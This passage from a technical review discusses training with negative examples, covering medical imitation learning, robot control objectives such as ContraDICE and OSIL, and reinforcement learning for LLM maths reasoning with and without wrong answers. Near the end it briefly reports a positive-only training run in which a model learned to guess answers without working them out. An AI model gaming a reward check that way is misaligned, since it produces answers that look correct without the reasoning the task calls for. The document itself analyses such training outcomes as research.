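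Sampling new endings isn't possible with old medical records. For such data, Islam proposes CHALIDE, which groups successful behaviour into strategies and looks for the points where a failed trajectory departs from them. Training then pushes the policy away from the recorded behaviour only at those points. In the dissertation, Islam only outlines CHALIDE and tests a different method, CCHAL, which also looks for decisions that separate success from failure.

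For each recorded state, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar states in successful trajectories and the 15 most similar in failed ones, then compares the actions taken. With two possible actions, a decision scores 0.21 before rescaling if treatment was chosen in 12 of the 15 successful cases and 3 of the 15 failed ones. It scores zero if treatment was equally common in both groups. The behaviour model learns only from successes, with more weight on high-scoring decisions. Failures also help to train a reward function that ranks successful trajectories above failed ones. The reward's parameters have fixed limits, so the term that penalises failures can't grow indefinitely.

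Islam tested CCHAL on three sets of hospital records and one from a tutoring system. The table gives the Jaccard score, which measures how much CCHAL's choices overlapped with the recorded decisions, with 1 being a perfect match. THEMES is an earlier method without CCHAL's additions.

| Data | THEMES | CCHAL without failures in reward training | Full CCHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.540 | 0.794 |
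| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.468 | 0.605 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 0.883 | 0.776 | 0.890 |
| Tutoring system | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.633 |

Islam attributes the gap between the last two columns to the failures. But on the hospital data, CCHAL without the failures scores below THEMES, which doesn't use failures this way either. Removing either of CCHAL's other two components lowers the hospital scores by almost the same amount. Something about the incomplete versions seems to work badly, so the comparison probably exaggerates the failures' contribution. The full CCHAL's gain over THEMES is much smaller, at 0.01 to 0.09.

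### When a negative is mislabelled

Harder negatives are also more likely to be correct answers. According to *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, negatives mined from existing documents may be correct matches that nobody labelled. Wrong options in an exam are safer negatives because the question's author has already ruled them out.

The harm from labelling a good reply as bad depends on whether the positives contain the same behaviour. Suppose A makes up all the good examples in the lamp case, and 10% of the replies labelled bad are really good. If those replies are A, A's coefficient in the simple objective is 1 − 0.1λ, which stays positive until λ reaches 10. If they are B, the useful question missing from the positives, B's coefficient is −0.1λ, so any λ above zero pushes B's probability towards zero. Bounding the negative term slows this push as B becomes rare, but doesn't reverse it.

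Automatic marking can penalise correct work. In the GRPO study, one of the penalised maths solutions had the right answer in the wrong format. If the format matters, penalising it separately would avoid training the policy away from sound reasoning. Outcome labels are harder to correct. A patient may go into shock despite good treatment, and every decision in that record then counts as part of a failure.

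The negatives to which the policy gives the highest probability per token are the most likely to be good replies with the wrong label, so they are worth reading before training. Estimating the overall error rate requires a separate random sample. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen negatives are good, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%.

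## Robots and control tasks

So far the policy has chosen from a list of tokens, replies or actions. A robot's policy usually outputs numbers instead, such as a speed or the angle of a joint, and this changes how the simple objective fails. Training can converge to an action that nobody demonstrated.

### Overshooting the expert

The usual policy for continuous actions is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the robot samples its action from that distribution. The log-probability of an action a (strictly, its log-density) is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ, plus a constant.

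Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a corridor. A speed of 1 metre per second is the good example, and standing still is the bad one. If σ is fixed, the simple objective is, up to a constant,

J(μ) = (−(1 − μ)² + λμ²) / (2σ²).

The objective's derivative is zero when 1 − μ + λμ = 0, so the best mean is 1/(1 − λ). This mean is 2 metres per second at λ = 0.5, twice the expert's speed, and 10 metres per second at λ = 0.9. When λ is 1 or more, the objective has no maximum.

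The mean overshoots because the good example no longer changes it once the robot reaches the expert's speed, but the bad example still moves it further from the bad speed. In general, the overshoot is λ/(1 − λ) times the gap between the average good action and the average bad one. If good and bad demonstrations differ only in how the robot moves its wrist, only the wrist overshoots.

If the policy chose from a list of actions, this objective would have no optimum for any λ above zero, because standing still never appears among the positives and its probability could be pushed towards zero indefinitely. A bell curve can't keep moving away from the bad action without also moving away from the good one, and for λ below 1 the loss from leaving the good action eventually outweighs the gain from avoiding the bad one. In a situation with only failures on record, there is no good action to hold the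 mean back, so it still moves away without limit.

The gradient fades as the mean approaches 2, so the training curves look normal despite the overshoot. The overshoot is visible in the log-probability of held-out good actions, which ends up 50 below its peak when σ = 0.1. On a real robot, the motor limits may stop it, but then the robot drives at full speed.

In their block-stacking task, Abdolmaleki and colleagues also imitated everything the robot had recorded. Such an anchor can pull the mean back towards the recorded average. In the corridor example, if the average recorded speed is 0.5 and this imitation has weight κ, the best mean is (1 + 0.5κ)/(1 − λ + κ). At λ = 0.5, the mean matches the expert's speed of 1 when κ = 1 and falls to 0.8 when κ = 2.

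### When the spread has an optimum

Most policies learn σ as well. Let v+ and v− be the variances of the good and bad actions in one situation, and d the gap between their averages. With the mean at its best value, the objective becomes

J(σ) = −(1 − λ) log σ − S/(2σ²), where S = v+ − λv− − λd²/(1 − λ).

If S is positive, J has a maximum at σ² = S/(1 − λ). If S is zero or negative, J grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and the policy concentrates on a single action beyond the expert's. The table shows both cases for good actions averaging 1 and bad ones averaging 0, each with a standard deviation of 1.

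| λ | Best mean | Best spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | none; shrinks towards zero |

The limit on λ here is 0.38. It falls to 0.17 if the standard deviations are 0.5, and to 0.01 if they are 0.1, so negative examples can be given the least weight when the demonstrations are careful and consistent. With several independent joints, each must pass the test separately, so one precise joint can make the whole robot fail.

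A robot rarely records two actions in exactly the same state, so a flexible network may treat v+ as almost zero everywhere. Even training on positive examples alone then shrinks the spread, but around the expert's action. Setting a minimum σ prevents the collapse but brings back the fixed-spread case, including its overshoot.

Some problems come from the bell curve itself. Suppose the robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1, and the bad action is to drive straight ahead, at 0. The good and bad actions both average 0, so for every λ below 1 the best mean is also 0, straight into the obstacle, and the bad examples only widen the curve.

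The unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p), doesn't carry over directly to continuous actions, because p is then a probability density and the penalty is undefined when p exceeds 1. At the centre of a bell curve with σ = 0.1, for example, the density is about 4.

### Deciding what to copy

These problems are easier to avoid if the bad data only help decide how strongly to copy each recorded action. ContraDICE (Hoang et al., May 2025) works this way. It minimises the objective described earlier, KL(π‖good) − λ·KL(π‖bad), computed over how often the robot visits each state-action pair.

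Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex in these visit frequencies, d, for λ up to 1. Each divergence contains a d log d term, and the two terms combine to give (1 − λ)·d log d. The rest of the objective is linear in d. The result is specific to KL, because with other divergences of the same family the objective can be concave wherever the expert never goes.

If the robot could choose its visit frequencies freely, the optimum would be proportional to (good/bad^λ)^(1/(1 − λ)). For the three actions in the earlier example, this gives (0.92, 0.08, 0.004) at λ = 0.5, whereas the simple objective had no optimum. Convexity doesn't guarantee an optimum for continuous actions, though. If good and bad actions follow bell curves and the variance of the bad ones is at most λ times that of the good ones, the objective falls without limit as the policy's mean moves away. With equal variances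 the optimum exists, but its mean is again 1/(1 − λ).

The final training step removes the overshoot. The method has three stages:

1. Two classifiers learn to tell good data and bad data from a pool of good and unlabelled data. If a classifier gives probability c, then c/(1 − c) estimates how much more common that behaviour is in the labelled set than in the pool. The log of the good ratio minus λ times the log of the bad ratio gives a score, Ψ.
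2. A value function, Q, estimates how well things will go in the long run after each action, since a harmless-looking move can lead to trouble later. Its loss weights each recorded step by exp(Ψ/(1 − λ)).
3. The policy imitates the pool, with each action weighted by exp(Q/β), where β is a temperature.

Suppose the classifiers give a step probability 0.8 of being good and 0.2 of being bad, so the ratios are 4 and 0.25. The step's weight in the second stage is 4 at λ = 0 and 256 at λ = 0.6. If the two probabilities are swapped, the weight falls from 1/4 to 1/256. The bad data therefore greatly widen the gap between the weights of good and bad steps, and the weights become extreme as λ approaches 1.

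Every weight in the third stage is positive, so training never pushes the policy away from an action. In the corridor, the best mean is a weighted average of recorded speeds, so it stays between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the data must contain some good behaviour.

### The eighteen datasets

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. Eight datasets involve running or hopping bodies, eight involve a robot hand, and two involve a kitchen. Each run used one expert trajectory, plus ten bad trajectories for the running and hopping tasks or 25 for the others. It also used a large unlabelled set that mixed weak behaviour with some additional expert trajectories. A score of 0 matches random actions, and a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

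| Method | Labelled data used | Unlabelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert trajectory | good | no | 2.9 |
| Cloning the unlabelled data | none | yes | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier method | good | yes | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without bad data | good | yes | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | good and bad | yes | 94.1 |
| SafeDICE, an earlier method | bad | yes | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB, an adapted earlier method | good and bad | yes | 9.2 |

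Only the comparison between 78.8 and 94.1 isolates the effect of the bad examples. ContraDICE scored higher with them on all 18 datasets, although five datasets account for about two thirds of the total gain. On the hardest robot-hand task, moving a ball to a target, adding bad examples raised the score with one kind of unlabelled data from 34.5 to 92.1.

The two low scores at the bottom are weak evidence about negative examples in general. SafeDICE received no expert trajectory, because it has no way to use one. DWBC-GB is the researchers' own adaptation of a method for good and unlabelled data. Its printed formula divides by c(1 − c), where c is the difference between two classifier outputs, so it is undefined whenever the outputs are equal.

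The bad data in this test were unusually informative because they came from the same source as the weak part of the unlabelled set, and that set included the bad trajectories themselves. In one version of the running task, the unlabelled data are thousands of steps of random movement plus 30 expert trajectories. Ten labelled examples of the random movement train the classifier to discount it, and most of what remains is expert data.

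Hoang and colleagues defend the overlap as practical because a user could draw trajectories from an unlabelled dataset and sort them by hand. That is a reasonable way to collect labels, but real datasets contain many kinds of failure, and a small sample can miss some of them. The test also labels trajectories more by their source than by what is wrong with them. For the robot hand, one of the two "bad" sets consists of human demonstrations. The results show that ContraDICE can separate strong behaviour from weak, but not that it avoids rare dangerous actions in otherwise competent behaviour.

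In the comparison in *DexDICE* (2026), SafeDICE exceeded the permitted safety cost on 20 of 38 tasks, which the paper attributes to bad examples that didn't cover parts of the unsafe region. ContraDICE wasn't in the comparison, but its classifiers would also have to extrapolate to failures that nobody recorded.

Performance also depends on tuning. Hoang and colleagues set λ separately for each dataset, between 0.2 and 0.8, and β between 3 and 30. On one hopping dataset, the score rose from 7.9 at β = 10 to 67.4 at β = 20 and 94.4 at β = 30, although they describe β as easy to tune. Someone with a real robot would need test runs to find a good value. Values of λ at or above 1, which required a modified objective, didn't perform well.

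More expert trajectories can replace bad ones. Without bad trajectories, ContraDICE reached its best performance with three to five expert trajectories, and Hoang and colleagues estimate that one expert trajectory is as useful as two to five bad ones. On the running tasks, ILID, which discards recorded steps that don't connect to good behaviour, could do better than the positive-only ContraDICE when there were many expert trajectories. So the case for using bad trajectories here is strongest when a second or third expert demonstration is hard to get. *DualCOIL*, presented at ICML 2026, has a nearly identical abstract and appears to be the same method under a new name.

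### Learning safety without an expert

Sometimes nobody can label any trajectory as safe, but examples of unsafe behaviour are easy to find. A fleet operator, for example, may have a huge archive of ordinary driving and a folder of recordings of drivers running red lights. SafeDICE addresses this case. According to *SafeMIL* (2025), it estimates how often the preferred policy visits each state and action, then imitates that estimate.

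If the archive contains only safe and unsafe driving, subtracting the unsafe part can in principle recover the safe part. Suppose 40% of the archive is unsafe, and drivers speed up at an amber light 30% of the time in the whole archive and 60% of the time in the unsafe part. Safe drivers then do so (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60)/0.60 = 10% of the time. This is the formula for the simple objective's optimum, with the archive in place of p+ and λ equal to the unsafe share. Because the unsafe driving is part of the archive, a result can be negative only through errors in the estimates.

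Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that many real driving trips are slightly risky, so subtracting the worst ones doesn't make the rest safe. Their method learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, training the cost model to give a trip from the unsafe folder a higher total cost than one from the archive. Some of these comparisons are wrong because some archive trips are just as dangerous, but Burnwal and colleagues report that this didn't hurt performance, probably because the archive is safer on average.

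OSIL then clones the whole archive while penalising the expected future cost of the policy's own actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, total cost stays between 0 and 100, so the policy can't gain indefinitely by moving further from the bad data. The penalty's weight rises by a factor of about 2.7 if the policy's actions cost one unit more than the recorded ones, and falls again as the policy becomes safer. Burnwal and colleagues report that, averaged over speed-limited and navigation tasks, OSIL achieves high returns at low cost, with an advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best baseline.

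In all of these methods, the robot learns how to do the job from the archive. In an older approach, it learns from a reward instead. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains an agent to earn reward while making the states it visits as different as possible from those of a bad demonstrator.

The simple objective fails when there are only bad examples. If standing still is the only example, J is λμ²/(2σ²), and the robot can always improve it by driving faster in either direction. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) instead builds on the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most varied behaviour that satisfies the other requirements. It turns the problem into learning a Q-function, also uses unlabelled data, and reports better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. Avoidance alone still can't specify a task,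 because there are usually far more ways to avoid a mistake than to do something useful.

### Judging a failure by its goal

A robot can also produce its own good and bad examples. Suppose it sets out for point B and ends up at point C. Goal-conditioned supervised learning relabels the trip as a demonstration of how to reach C and trains the robot to imitate it. Every trip becomes training data, but the robot never learns that these actions were a poor way to get to B, and the training can reinforce its mistakes.

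Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, use each trip twice. Their network estimates the probability p that an action in a given state will lead to a given goal. For C, training raises p towards 1. For B, it moves p towards a target q, which is the estimated similarity between B and the place where the robot ended up. The loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

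When q = 0, this loss is exactly the unlikelihood penalty. It works for continuous actions because p is the probability of success, not the density of the action. When q is above zero, the loss also has a finite optimum. The push on the logit is q − p, so an action with p = 0.8 and a target of 0.1 gets a push of −0.7. The push shrinks to zero as p approaches 0.1. A near miss therefore gets a milder correction than a trip in the wrong direction.

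Another advantage is that the success probabilities of different actions don't have to add up to 1. Lowering one doesn't automatically raise the others, so the squeezing effect can occur only through shared weights. With discrete actions, the robot picks the action with the highest success probability.

The similarity measure comes from the robot's own trajectories: two states count as close if they tend to occur near each other in them. This works even when straight-line distance is misleading, as with two rooms separated by a wall. However, the robot may judge two places far apart only because it hasn't found the door yet. Zhang and colleagues report that the method matched or beat leading alternatives on discrete and continuous tasks, and that the negative feedback became more useful as training progressed.

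### Whether failures should touch the policy

In April 2026, *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* proposed a stricter rule, that failures should be used to estimate how good a situation is but never be included in the policy's loss. The argument is that a collision shows which places are dangerous but not what the robot should have done there.

The researchers collected 200,000 steps from a simulated wheeled robot, 90% from successful trips and 10% from trips that ended in a collision. The policy learned to copy the successful steps, with more weight on those with higher estimated value, so the failed trips could affect it only by changing these weights.

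| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Value-weighted imitation, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| The same, with failures mixed in throughout | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Failures in the value estimate only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

The order of the results fits the rule, but the differences are small. Each test covered 50 trips in each of three rooms and was repeated three times, for a total of 450 trips. The figures correspond to 59 collisions for cloning and 49 for the new method, a gap that chance could easily produce. In real rooms, the new method completed its routes while the others hit obstacles or got stuck, but the paper shows example routes and gives no rates.

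The experiment doesn't test a negative term, because in the run with failures mixed in, the policy also imitated the failed steps, with smaller but still positive weights. Copying collisions unsurprisingly caused more of them. That run presumably also drew about 10% of its value-training data from collisions, compared with 1.5% for the new method, so the two differ in more than the policy loss.

*Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) subtracts failures from the policy's loss. The robot policy uses camera images and an instruction to turn random noise into a sequence of movements. Different noise gives different movements, so the policy can pass an obstacle on either side without averaging the two routes.

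For each attempt, the method adds a small random change to the planned movement, executes the result and records whether the task succeeded. The loss is the squared distance between the planned and executed movements, multiplied by +1 after a success and −1 after a failure. Minimising it moves the plan towards changes that worked and away from those that didn't.

Squared error is the log-likelihood of a bell curve with fixed spread, up to sign and scale, so this is the same case as the corridor example. The failure term has no limit on its own. Yao and colleagues keep more than twice as many successes as failures in each batch, which puts λ below 0.5. On the real robot they used eight successes to two failures, or λ = 0.25. They also discard each batch after one update, so the push away from failures is proportional to the small change the robot has just tried and can't grow as it would with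 a fixed set of failures.

The subtraction is safer still because the random changes average zero. If the changes that worked for a particular plan were to the left on average, those that failed must have been to the right, so moving away from the failures means moving, on average, in the same direction as the successes. When about 95% of attempts succeed, counting failures as −1 instead of 0 doubles the average update and barely increases its noise.

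This fits the paper's one comparison that isolates the effect of failures, in which the policy improved faster on ten simulated tasks when it trained on failures as well as successes. The paper gives this result only as a curve. Over all 40 simulated tasks, the complete method raised the success rate from 94.8% to 97.2%. On a real robot picking up a bowl, successes rose from 32 to 54 in 100 attempts after 150 updates. The paper doesn't include a real-robot run trained only on successes, so it is unknown how much the failures contributed there.

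The navigation rule is a sensible default for old recordings of whole crashes. Most actions in such a recording were fine, which is why methods such as CHALIDE look for the point where things went wrong. The recorded actions also aren't small random changes to the current plan. But "never" is too strong even for recorded data, since Abdolmaleki and colleagues' block-stacking robot improved a great deal when its training subtracted failures, with a label for each step and an anchor.

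## Reasoning models trained with and without negatives

Maths is convenient for testing whether wrong answers add anything to training on right ones, because a language model can attempt thousands of problems while a program checks its final answers. Robot trials are much slower. In the comparisons below, right answers alone usually produce at least three quarters of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Wrong answers do more to preserve the variety of solutions, and they matter more on tasks the model could hardly do before training.

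### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both runs should generate the same number of answers, because generation often takes most of the compute. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the positive-only run trains on those 600 and discards the other 400. That is a fair comparison if the question is what training on the 400 wrong answers adds once they have been generated. The two runs should also make the same number of updates, which doesn't happen automatically when the positive-only run has fewer examples per batch.

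Each run also needs its own learning rate. Right and wrong answers carry equal total weight in GRPO, so discarding the wrong ones removes half the weight, and the best learning rate for the full method may not suit training on right answers alone. Other settings, such as a KL penalty, should be the same across runs.

The last requirement is to measure both pass@1, the model's accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 50% and 99.6%. Pass@k matters in practice when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt.

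To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers generate n answers, count the c right ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With eight answers, two of them right, there are 70 ways to choose four, and 15 of those contain no right answer, so pass@4 is 79%.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises a finding by Yue and colleagues that, as k increases, the original model eventually overtakes the one trained by reinforcement learning. Rare successes and lucky guesses matter here because both can raise pass@k substantially when k is large. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

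### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight fresh answers to each problem. One run used only the right answers, with a reward of +1, and another used only the wrong ones, with a reward of −1. A weighted run used both but multiplied the reward for right answers by 0.1, so each wrong answer counted ten times as much as a right one.

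| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model trained only by penalizing wrong answers nearly matched GRPO at one attempt and kept all of the original model's pass@256 on MATH. The model trained only on right answers fell below the original on MATH from four attempts onwards, and trailed it by 5.7 points at 256.

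The AIME figures are much less certain. The test has only 30 problems, so 53.3% against 46.7% means 16 problems solved instead of 14. Zhu and colleagues generated 256 answers per problem, so the estimate at k = 256 uses a single set of answers for each problem, with no averaging over different sets. They warn that such estimates have high variance.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) is subtitled "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price". If that holds without exception, training on wrong answers alone must lower pass@k on MATH at some k above 256.

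The comparison was only partly fair. Every run generated the same number of answers per batch, but the one-sided runs trained on fewer of them. If accuracy on the training problems was similar to the test accuracy of 63%, a batch of 8,192 answers initially gave the positive run about 5,200 examples and the negative run about 3,000. GRPO and PPO had a small KL penalty, while the one-sided runs had none because they worked better without it. Zhu and colleagues report one policy learning rate for all the runs.

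They also trained Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode that writes out long reasoning before answering. With that mode off, training only by penalising wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the untrained model's 94.5% with the mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training on right answers alone did not improve the score. The model clearly had the skill before training, and penalising errors was enough to make it use that skill with thinking mode off.

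With training on wrong answers alone, however, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. The weighted run showed no such decline, which suggests that a small amount of positive training is enough to prevent it.

### Why penalising errors preserved variety

The positive-only and negative-only runs have the same objective when trained on fresh samples. If P is the probability of answering a question correctly, positive-only training maximises P and negative-only training minimises 1 − P, which is equivalent. With unlimited samples, their first updates would therefore be identical, apart from details such as the adjustment for answer length. In reinforcement-learning terms, the positive-only run rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, while the negative-only run uses 0 and −1, so only the baseline differs.

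The updates differ when there are few samples. Suppose a model can answer a question using two right methods, each with probability 25%, or a wrong method with probability 50%. The model writes a single answer, and training takes one step of size 1 on it.

| | Right method 1 | Right method 2 | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| After rewarding an answer by method 1 | 51.5% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
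| After penalising a wrong answer | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.1% |

Rewarding method 1 and penalising the wrong method help by about the same amount, but rewarding method 1 also takes probability from method 2, which is equally good. Method 1 then appears more often in the next batch, so it gets rewarded more often. Penalising the wrong method raises the other methods' probabilities in proportion to their current values, so the two correct methods stay equally likely.

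This is essentially Zhu and colleagues' explanation. They add that tokens with probability near 1, such as ordinary grammar, receive only a small penalty when they appear in a wrong answer, and that training on a question ends once the model no longer gets it wrong. In their measurements, entropy on held-out problems stayed close to the original model's under negative-only training but dropped quickly under positive-only training.

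The explanation depends on the penalised token being probable. When it is improbable, the squeezing effect described earlier makes the model's most probable token even more probable instead. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this by changing the weight on selected tokens. Stronger penalties on the most probable tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while stronger penalties on the least probable ones lowered it. Fresh samples consist mostly of tokens that are probable under the current model, which helps to explain why negatives preserved variety in these runs.

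### How close right answers come on their own

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave positive-only training a fairer test by tuning each method separately. Their simplest method, RAFT, generates four answers to each problem, keeps the right ones and raises their likelihood. RAFT++ adds the importance ratio and clipping that GRPO uses. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

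| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on right answers alone, with the ratio and clipping, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Plain RAFT, which lacks both corrections, trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points, so a study that compares the two will exaggerate how much the wrong answers contributed. The experiment didn't measure pass@k, the metric on which Zhu and colleagues found that discarding wrong answers hurt performance most.

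Xiong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between RAFT++ and GRPO to the model's outputs becoming less varied. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy steadier on Llama and improved RAFT++ late in training, which suggests that training without negatives can provide some of the same benefit.

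GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, although both train on wrong answers. The biggest improvement to REINFORCE came from dropping questions where all four answers were wrong. GRPO automatically gives these questions zero weight, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. Dropping questions where all the answers were right helped little, as did dividing the centered rewards by their standard deviation.

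This explanation is incomplete. Subtracting each question's average reward also gives all-wrong questions zero weight, yet making only that change to REINFORCE didn't increase the reward. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only run also trained on all-wrong questions and still did well. Such questions were probably much rarer in that run than in Llama's training, since the original Qwen model solved 88% of MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts. If Llama's training questions were as hard as its test questions, it would have got all four answers wrong on at least 57% of them.

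Xiong and colleagues suggest that judging a whole solution by its final answer may be too coarse for negatives to help much. Setlur and colleagues saw gains from assigning credit to each step, which fits that view.

### Modelling wrong answers through the policy

In *NFT* (2025), Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a way to include wrong answers while still training by maximum likelihood. Suppose the old policy answers a question correctly with probability r. Its answers are then a mixture of right ones and wrong ones:

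old policy = r × (distribution of right answers) + (1 − r) × (distribution of wrong answers).

The goal is to turn the policy into the distribution of right answers. Rearranging the mixture gives the distribution of wrong answers that any candidate policy implies, which Chen and colleagues call the implicit negative policy:

(old policy − r × new policy) / (1 − r).

Training makes the recorded wrong answers more likely under this implied distribution, which makes them less likely under the policy itself. This doesn't require a second network. If R is an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then up to constants the loss is −log(rR) for a right answer and −log(1 − rR) for a wrong one.

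By Bayes' rule, rR is the probability, implied by the new policy, that the answer is right. The method, called NFT, therefore amounts to training a yes-or-no classifier of correctness that is implicit in the policy. Its loss on wrong answers has the same form as the unlikelihood penalty, with rR in place of the token's probability.

The penalty weakens as a wrong answer becomes less likely. At r = 0.5, its push on the log-probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.05 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before (R = 0.1). If the answer instead becomes more likely, the push grows, reaching 19 at R = 1.9 and infinity at R = 2. Chen and colleagues cap part of this growth, which reduces the 19 to 1.9, and report that looser caps hurt accuracy. In practice, they apply the loss to each token separately but still use the success rate of the whole answer as r.

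The NFT paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on wrong answers alone would recover the distribution of right answers. It also shows that NFT and GRPO have the same gradient when the samples are strictly fresh and hard questions get a suitable extra weight.

The experiments compared NFT with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on right answers, using the same questions and general settings. Over six benchmarks, NFT averaged 51.7% accuracy and rejection fine-tuning 48.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 59.2% and 52.8%. Chen and colleagues estimate that right answers account for about 80% of the gain for the larger model. They suggest that negatives matter more in larger models, but the evidence comes from only two models, one of them already specialised in maths. Their version of rejection fine-tuning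 also appears closer to RAFT than to RAFT++, so a stronger version might have narrowed both gaps.

### Other models and unfamiliar tasks

Most of these results come from Qwen models solving maths problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, checked whether that combination is special. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen's training data probably included some of the test problems.

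They trained both models for 300 steps on right answers, on wrong answers, and on both. The full method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. On MATH-500, training on wrong answers alone raised Qwen's score from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to DAPO's 71.0%. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Qwen initially solved 1.5% of the time, training on wrong answers alone didn't improve Qwen's score, and Llama's fell from 0.8% to zero.

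Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model is already good at the task. It doesn't seem to depend on memorised test questions, because it also helped both models on invented arithmetic operations that showed no sign of contamination. Llama's maths results fit the conclusion less well. Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak at maths, but training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH-500 score from 32.5% to 36.9%, slightly above the 35.7% from right answers alone. The method's failures elsewhere may therefore have more to do with starting close to zero.

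Learning is difficult for a model that starts with accuracy near zero. If it is right 1.5% of the time, each penalty on a wrong answer raises the right answer's logit by only 0.015, while lowering the sampled mistake's logit by up to 1. Most of the update moves probability from one mistake to another. With training on right answers, the model needs about 67 attempts on average to produce one, and the update then raises its logit by 0.985. The average increase per attempt is the same for both methods, but only the updates on right answers clearly identify what to do.

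Wrong answers still helped on the puzzles when combined with right ones. The table shows how much of the full method's gain training on right answers alone achieved.

| Comparison | Before | Right answers only | Right and wrong | Share of gain from right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, MATH | 63.2 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 83% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B, maths | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 99% |
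| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3B, maths | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 95% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 7B, maths | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 32B, maths | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 78% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 98% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, puzzles | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama 8B, puzzles | 0.8 | 13.0 | 21.0 | 60% |

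The puzzle runs all used DAPO's settings, so tuning the positive-only runs might have closed some of the gap.

Tang and colleagues disagree more directly with Zhu and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only positive or only negative answers improved the training reward, but training on both improved it more. On a Qwen model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, training on either kind alone harmed the model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the positive-only run learned to guess answers without working them out, and the negative-only run eventually produced garbled text.

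The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into groups of 32 and so made 16 updates per batch, whereas Zhu and colleagues made four. If Tang and colleagues' 300 steps were 300 batches, they made about 4,800 updates, far more than Zhu and colleagues had made when they saw negative-only training decline.

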